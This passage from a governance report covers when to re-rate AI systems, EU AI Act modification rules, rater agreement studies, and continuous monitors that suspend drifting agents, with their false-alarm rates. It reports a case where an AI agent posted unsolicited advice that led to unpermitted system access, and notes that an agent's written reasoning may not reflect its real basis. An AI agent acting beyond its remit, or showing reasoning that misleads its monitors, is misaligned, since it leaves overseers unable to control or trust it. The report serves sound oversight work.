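| Growth in users | A tutoring program grows from 9,000 pupils to 30,000 | Population reach |
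| Model update | A supplier replaces the model behind the companion | All four |
| Weaker safeguard | The bank halves its number of loan officers | Decision impact |
| Change in a connected system | A credit agency changes how it calculates a figure that the loan model uses | Decision impact |
| Incident | The office agent sends confidential terms to the wrong client | Whichever rating should have anticipated it |

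Changes in connected systems are easy to miss. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now raise alarms at the wrong times, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. The hospital needs a record of which systems use which outputs so that it knows to check the second system. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software acts on such a record automatically. When an agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running.

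After a model update, an organisation has to find out whether the system behaves differently. A report from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses measuring this directly, by comparing the models' capabilities or individual answers, or indirectly, from signs in the process that changed the model. A firm that buys its model will usually have to make the direct comparison, since only the supplier knows the process. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its model changes and restore it only after it passes its tests again. This is safe, but a firm whose supplier updates the model every month would often be without its agent. If the supplier keeps the old version available for a while, the firm can test the new one before it switches.

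An incident can reveal a route to harm that no rating covered. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes a March 2026 case at Meta in which an AI agent posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum. The post set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. An assessor who considered only what the agent itself could change would probably have rated it low-risk.

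Someone also has to notice when a trigger occurs. A request for a new tool goes to whoever manages access, and that person can require a new rating before approving it. The number of users can grow without anyone approving it, so the operator should set an alert below the limit, perhaps at 8,000 people if the next band starts at 10,000. Reclassification should also lower ratings when risk falls. If the companion's operator proves that it has deleted the stored histories, lowering the rating promptly gives other operators a reason to delete theirs.

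### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use as a new system if it undergoes a "substantial modification". The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

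*Recital 128*, a passage from the Act's preamble on the European Commission's website, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them. If the loan model's provider had planned to retrain it monthly on new applications and set limits on how far the results could move, retraining within those limits would probably not count as a substantial modification.

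CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties, even though it bought the original software.

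Other changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the system for all its job vacancies, or lower the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score only adjusts a setting that the vendor supplied, but it changes who gets an interview. Whether such changes require a new assessment depends partly on what the original one covered. A provider can avoid later assessments by defining the first one broadly, but it then has more to test at the start.

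The definition works poorly for general-purpose assistants, which have no original assessment to compare with. If a supplier gives its assistant planning abilities and access to a company's records, the assistant might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone deciding to use it for that. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose badly suited to such cases.

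The Act's trigger is also much narrower than the list in the table. The companion and the office agent are not high-risk under the Act, so a change to either cannot be a substantial modification. Using the office agent to evaluate staff would make it high-risk, and the firm would become its provider. But longer memory, a million more users or permission to pay invoices would not make either system high-risk, so an organisation that reassessed only when the law required it would miss all three changes.

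### Scheduled review and continuous rescoring

A list of triggers works only for changes that somebody notices. Scheduled reviews can catch some of the others. If the bank reviewed each of its 400 systems once a year, it would review about eight a week, and an unreported change would go unnoticed for six months on average.

Scheduled reviews are most useful for finding small changes that have added up. Suppose the bank reassesses the loan model whenever an update raises the rate of wrongful refusals by more than 0.5 percentage points. Eight updates could each add 0.2 points without triggering a reassessment, but together they would add 1.6 points, or 800 more wrongful refusals among 50,000 applicants. A scheduled review will find this increase if the bank compares the model with the last version it fully assessed, but may miss it if the bank checks only the latest update.

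CERRE, a think tank, suggests that regulators could consider a periodic check of this kind but warns about the cost. Its work on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, and CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Its suggestion is therefore some evidence that industry could accept such a check.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that risk tiers set at deployment miss changes in behaviour and that people react too slowly, citing an attack that spread through a network in 27 seconds. Their proposed system, AGIL, would score every interaction for sensitive data, false statements, unusual behaviour and unauthorised actions. It would then permit, modify or block the interaction, or refer it to a person, usually within a tenth of a second. They describe AGIL as a theoretical framework and only compare its design with three past incidents.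 Nobody has tested it in use.

Narayanan and Nagaraj have tested their monitor only in their own simulation. The monitor compares an agent's written reasoning with a baseline from approved runs. A small shift triggers human review, and a large or lasting one takes the agent offline. In the simulation, the monitor took every agent with artificial drift offline and left the healthy ones running. However, a common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the riskiest tier, when the target was 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this, but a bank using the common method would soon have learned to ignore the alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj also accept that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its output.

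SafetyDrift has the most detailed test of the three, but its monitor analyzed recorded runs and never stopped a live agent. Its false alarms could also overwhelm staff. If the office agent did 1,000 tasks a day and ten of them would leak data, the test rates imply nine or ten correct warnings and about 117 false ones, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct.

None of these tests shows that continuous rescoring prevents harm in a working organisation, and none of the three systems measures attachment or counts the people affected. Automatic monitoring is still useful for stopping an agent quickly. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep an agent's tier separate from its status, so the software can suspend the agent within moments without changing its tier. This division is sensible because a tier determines staffing, testing and appeals, which an organisation cannot rearrange every time a score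 changes.

### When the office agent starts paying invoices

Suppose the office agent's firm joins a group with 20,000 staff. The group gives all of them the agent and lets it pay invoices.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decision impact | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | 3 | 3 |
| Relationship depth | 1 | 1 |
| Population reach | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 3 |
| Position on the grid | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |

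Decision impact rises because a payment to the wrong account can be large and impossible to recover. Population reach rises because the agent now serves 20,000 people. If it also writes to 30 outside contacts for each of them, it reaches 620,000 people in total, still below the 1 million limit for a rating of 3.

Under the highest-rating rule, the agent's tier stays the same, because its memory had already put it in the top tier. A group that reviewed controls only when a tier changed would let the agent pay invoices under the controls it had for sending messages. The average rises, but it would have risen by the same amount if staff had begun to treat the agent as a close friend, which would call for different precautions. On the grid, the agent moves to the top level for decision impact, so a committee can see that the agent's decisions need new controls.

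The persistence rating stays at 3, but the agent's memory has become more dangerous. A fraudster might write to say that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent might save the new number. Previously, the agent could have repeated the false number in a message, but now it could send money to the fraudster. The group should make the agent take account numbers from a register that only staff can edit, and staff should confirm any change by calling a phone number they already have.

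The group also needs a limit on total payments. If only payments above £2,000 needed a person's approval, the agent could pay 500 false invoices of £1,900 each, a total of £950,000, without approval. A daily limit on the total would stop the payments much sooner, and a delay before each payment leaves the bank would give staff time to cancel it.

SafetyDrift's published rules would need changes before they could help. To pay a genuine invoice, the agent reads bank details, uses the network and does something irreversible. If the bank details counted as sensitive data, every correct payment would violate the rules.

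The group could make the two changes in stages, first giving the agent to more staff without the power to make payments, and then allowing payments in one department. If something went wrong, it would be easier to tell which change caused it. The group should rate the agent for its full planned use before the first stage, because otherwise each stage would look like a small step from the one before.

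## Checking whether raters agree and tiers track harm

An organisation needs to test whether different assessors give the same system the same rating, and whether systems in higher tiers go on to have more incidents, or worse ones. If assessors disagree, a system's tier depends on who rated it. But they could also agree on every rating and still put the harmless systems in the top tier. Researchers have tested agreement several times, but apparently they have never tested whether tiers track harm.

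### The CSET experiment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran a detailed test of agreement in 2020. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, describes how 361 online workers in the United States read short descriptions of AI systems and classified them, producing 1,831 classifications. The systems included a missile defence system, a tool that finds icebergs in satellite images and a program that scores loan applicants. Each worker used one of four frameworks:

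| Framework | What respondents rated | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine properties, including autonomy, impact, industry and type of data | High, medium, low, none |

Framework C uses "action" for systems that act without a person, "decision" for systems that make a recommendation that a person acts on, and "perception" for systems that only flag information for a person to evaluate.

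Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice. Framework C did best of the three two-dimension frameworks. Its respondents reached the 65% threshold on impact for five of eight systems and on autonomy for two. Individual respondents matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. Guessing among three levels would match about 33%. If errors on the two dimensions were independent, a respondent would get both ratings right for about 35% of systems.

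Framework D had a higher share of consistent ratings overall than Framework C (51% against 44%), but it also covered other properties, such as the system's industry, which respondents often found easier. On autonomy and impact alone, the two frameworks' shares were almost equal.

The 65% threshold allows frequent disagreement. If 65% of raters choose one of three levels, two raters picked at random will agree only about half the time. In a company where one person rates each system, a colleague could easily have given a different rating.

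Roughly half of the people who used Framework A could consult a short rubric of its dimensions and levels while they rated. Those without the rubric matched the experts on 43% of ratings, significantly fewer than those who had it. Each person supplied about ten ratings, so the total of 1,820 overstates the strength of the evidence, but a rubric takes almost no effort to provide.

Raters can also agree on the wrong answer. For a program that predicts harmful drug interactions, 76% of respondents using Framework D chose medium autonomy, while the experts chose low. The experts' answers are open to question too. They classed the credit-scoring program as non-critical, but the OECD's worked example, published a few months later, described credit scoring as a critical function. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of the two measures, partly because the experts sometimes disagreed among themselves.

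The experiment is a limited guide to how well a company's own assessors would do. Respondents took just under 11 minutes on average for the whole survey, and only 13% reported being highly familiar with AI. An assessor inside a company has more time and can question the developers. The 11 US government officials who took the survey matched the experts on 58% of ratings, only slightly more than the online workers' 52%, but that sample is too small to show that expertise makes little difference.

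The systems are also old, and nobody rated memory, relationship depth or reach. Persistence could be as hard to rate as autonomy, because short product descriptions rarely include what the product stores.

### Newer studies of agreement

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a language model rated the risk of 57 answers to medical cases twice and chose the same level 88% of the time. But a rater choosing at random, with a 92% chance of picking one level and an 8% chance of picking another, would choose the same level twice about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which accounts for chance agreement. The model's kappa was 0.16, where 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

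Specialists in the EU AI Act agree better than that, but not very well. In *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts checked the risk labels that a language model had given to possible uses of AI, and their kappa was 0.49. This may overstate their agreement, since they saw the model's labels and may have defaulted to them. One expert wanted a lower label for a system that identifies suspects in video footage because police need such evidence. That benefit doesn't change how much harm a mistaken identification could do, and a rubric could prevent this kind of disagreement by telling raters to leave benefits out.

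Two other studies compared a model's labels under the Act with people's. Both covered 138 uses, and agreement was 85% in *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) and 90% in *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025). The remaining 10% in the second study is worrying, because the experts thought they had too little information to classify those 14 uses, and the model labelled them all low-risk. A company that screened its systems with such a model might give the lowest risk ratings to the projects with the poorest documentation.

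In a small demonstration, *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) found that a language model was better at classifying prohibited and high-risk systems, which the Act describes in detail, than systems in the lower tiers. The companion chatbot would probably fall into one of those lower tiers.

Missing information also makes classification harder for people. The appliedAI study *AI Act* (2023) used drafts of the law to classify more than 100 company systems, but could not determine whether 40% of them were high-risk. For appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a language model and legal reviewers assessed 628 German start-ups under the final text, using public descriptions. They could not classify 69 of them and classified 25.4% of the rest as high-risk.

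The institute contrasts this figure with the European Commission's forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the forecast is about applications, whereas the institute labelled each start-up by its riskiest use, and the start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of the start-ups would have at least one high-risk use, so the forecast could still be right. Two departments of the same bank could likewise report very different shares of high-risk AI if one counted products and the other counted uses.

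### What helps raters agree

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company a web tool that turns the Act's classification rules into a series of questions. The employees struggled with the legal definitions and the law's scope, but clear explanations and practical examples helped them considerably. The study doesn't measure agreement, and the first 11 participants each classified a system from their own work, so their answers cannot show whether two people would rate the same system alike.

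The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The guidelines may well improve agreement between raters, but the studies described here on classification under the Act were all finished before they came out.

Raters also tend to agree more when they have evidence to inspect. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls and differed by one level on 11. Most disagreements concerned controls that were documented but left nothing to inspect, such as a security scan that no automatic check enforced.

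The same problem could arise with the office agent. If the firm's only evidence that staff can delete the agent's notes is a policy, one assessor might rate persistence 2 and another 3. A recorded test in which an employee deletes a note and then searches for anything derived from it would make disagreement much less likely.

Raters will still disagree on some questions however good the evidence is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's answers on mental health and agreed poorly on every criterion. They agreed least on whether the answers kept proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers. Their disagreement was systematic because they held different views on what an AI system should do for people.

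These experts rated answers rather than tiers, but an assessor of the companion faces similar questions. If one expert rates the companion's relationship with users 1 because it comforts people, and another rates it 3 because they think comfort should come from humans, an average of 2 represents neither view. Someone with authority has to choose between the two views and write that choice into the definitions of the levels.

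### One wrong score in ARC's example

A difference of one or two levels on a single dimension can decide a tier. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which puts an agent in the high tier if any of its twelve dimensions rates 3, rates a typical transaction agent as medium. Two of the agent's scores don't fit the framework's own definitions:

| Dimension | What the agent does | Published score | Score that fits the definitions |
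|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Executes purchases and payments | 1 (reads or advises) | 3 (full authority to execute transactions) |
| Persistence | Uses transaction and account history across sessions | 2 (memory within a session) | 3 (long-term memory) |

Correcting either score would move the agent to the high tier but raise its average only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.42 with the first correction or to 1.33 with the second.

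Liu, Saxena and Asthana present their framework's scores as illustrations of typical agents. An agent that only proposed purchases would deserve a lower score for action authority, but they describe this one as executing actions autonomously. They are also inconsistent about memory. They say a knowledge assistant that personalises its answers across sessions would rate 3 for persistence if it worked with regulated data, but their definition of persistence doesn't depend on the kind of data an agent handles.

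Liu, Saxena and Asthana acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and their own example suggests that even its designers can misapply it.

Under the highest-rating rule, one such slip can put an agent in the wrong tier. A mistaken 3 puts an agent in the high tier, and each extra dimension is another chance to make that mistake. An agent that deserves exactly one 3 will drop to a lower tier if the assessor misses it. An organisation with little time for second opinions should therefore ask for one on the scores that could change the tier. These are the 3 of a high-tier agent that has only one, and any score of a medium-tier agent that the agent's description seems to contradict.

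### Whether higher tiers have more incidents

No published study seems to show that any AI risk tier predicts incidents. ARC reports no such test, and its examples are typical profiles, so they have no incident records to compare with their tiers.

A database of AI incidents cannot, by itself, show how often systems in each tier fail. CSET used one to identify and classify more than 100 systems, and Aiken points out that the sample contains only systems whose failures reached the news. Suppose 1,000 systems were in use and 100 incidents each involved a different system, 60 of them high-tier. If 100 of the 1,000 systems were in the high tier, 60% of those failed, compared with about 4% of the others. If 600 were in the high tier, the failure rate was 10% in both groups, so the tier did not predict failure.

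A fair test would rate a set of systems first, then look for incidents with equal effort in every tier for at least a year. But if the controls attached to the tiers worked well, the high tier might have no more incidents than the rest, and the ratings would look useless even though they had directed the controls to the right systems. Closer monitoring has the opposite effect, because staff find more of the incidents in the systems they watch most. The bank can partly correct for the effect of controls by also counting the errors they caught, such as wrongful refusals that a reviewer overturned before the applicant heard about them.

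Few organisations have enough systems to run the test alone. Suppose the bank puts 40 of its 400 systems in the top tier, each with a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, while each of the other 360 has a 1% chance. On average, the top tier will have 2 incidents a year and the rest will have 3.6. But there is a 13% chance that the top tier will have none in a given year, even though its systems are five times as risky. Several banks could get a clearer answer by pooling their records if they used the same definitions of the tiers and of an incident.

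The companion would do well in such a test because nobody reports an incident when a user gradually stops calling her sister. To find out whether a high relationship rating predicts harm, researchers would have to survey users of many chatbots before and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who don't use one.

### Tiers based on expected harm

Claims about risk are easier to test if they contain numbers. A tier simply called "high" gives no probability to compare with what happens. Suppose instead that a tier meant each system in it had at most a 1% chance of causing a serious harm within a year. If five of its 100 systems did so, the claim would almost certainly be false, because the chance of five or more would be less than 1 in 200 if it were true. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, so it would not hold if they shared a model.

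Caputo and colleagues, in their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommend quantitative tiers wherever possible, following leading practice in nuclear power and aviation. The assessor traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, given who might use it and what protections are in place, and then estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. Unlike a test of capabilities alone, this estimate shows whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe, so a company can compare what different safeguards achieve for their cost. It also lets the public see how much risk a company has decided to accept on their behalf.

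Cybersecurity is the memo's best candidate for this treatment. Defenders already record attacks, so they have a baseline. AI systems will probably exploit weak targets before strong ones, so the estimates can be corrected using minor harms before major ones occur. The loan model has some of the same advantages, since the bank can measure how often reviewers overturn a refusal. The companion has neither a baseline nor a reporting system.

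Caputo and colleagues concede that numbers fail for harms that resist measurement, such as damage to fundamental rights, and where the margin of error is too wide to be useful. In those cases, they suggest that assessors describe a set of representative harms in detail. A system belongs in the top tier if one of these scenarios comes fully true and in a lower tier if it comes partly true. For the companion, the full scenario might be a user who has cut off her family and turns only to the chatbot in a crisis. A partial version might be users who cancel plans with friends to talk to it. If even scenarios are impossible, the memo's fallback is tiers defined by capabilities.

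The memo also proposes safety buffers, which put borderline systems in the higher tier. If a 5% chance of serious harm were unacceptable and estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a company would treat 2.5% as the limit. The buffer should be larger when the measurement is less certain and when the tier is higher. An organisation that uses ratings from 1 to 3 can apply the same idea by keeping the higher rating whenever two assessors disagree, until one of them finds evidence that resolves the disagreement.

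The memo supports this approach with experience from other industries and does not test it on AI systems. It concerns the most advanced models and dangers such as biological weapons, so a bank would have to adapt the approach considerably. Precise numbers can also mislead, because readers may trust an assessor's "2%" more than the word "medium" even when the assessor had no data and was guessing.

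### The incentive to rate one's own system low

Assessors make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that people tend to underestimate risks (optimism bias). A first estimate also pulls later ones towards it (anchoring). Teams want to avoid the delays and costs of a high rating, as does a company that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. Teams can also lower their standards gradually, accepting one small concern after another because nothing went wrong the last time.

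Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad guesses with 64 observable factors. An assessor asks whether anyone has tested a system for bias, what the results were for different groups, and how many incidents there have been, rather than how likely the system is to be biased. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one point to a rating that starts at 1. For example, a system that could expose sensitive data would rate 4 for impact if it had many users and its data were both very sensitive and very valuable.

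This makes it harder to overlook a risk, but someone still has to decide what counts as "many" or "very sensitive". The suggested formula for the final score also gives an optimistic team an easy way out:

Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Each rating runs from 1 to 5. A system with the worst ratings for likelihood and impact has a risk score of 5 if its controls are rated 4, but 0 if they are rated 5. A team that overrates its controls by one point can therefore make the most dangerous system appear to have no risk. Murphy and Matthews accept that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that their framework still needs testing to see whether it reduces incidents.

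Written reasons for each rating are useful with any formula. An assessor who has to note the evidence cannot enter a 1 without justifying it, and after an incident a reviewer can see which evidence was wrong. The notes should also explain why the rating isn't one level higher, since an optimistic team is most likely to skip that question.

A second rater should not see the first rating, which could anchor their judgement, and should not report to the manager whose launch depends on the result. Suppose each of two raters has a 30% chance of rating a system too low, and the organisation keeps the higher rating. If their errors are independent, the final rating will be too low 9% of the time. If shared training or pressure leads both to make the same mistake, it will be too low up to 30% of the time, and their agreement will make the rating look well supported.

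In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the EU AI Act's requirements into three categories with a kappa of 0.69, which is substantial agreement. But the study cautions that people with the same professional background can be consistent without their interpretation being right. A second rater for the companion should therefore come from another field, such as clinical psychology, even if the two raters then agree less often.

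Outside auditors can check for pressure that affects everyone in a company. They should sample the lower tiers heavily, because a team that wants to avoid scrutiny will try to get its system placed there. If 10% of the bank's lower-tier systems were rated too low, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would have to rate each system from the evidence before seeing its official tier.

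Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. They think outside auditors and government mandates would reduce but not remove this pressure, and they warn that companies may gain influence over the people who check them. An auditor who depends on a project team for next year's contract has much the same incentive to cut corners as the team. The bank can weaken that incentive by having its board choose and pay the auditors and replace them every few years.
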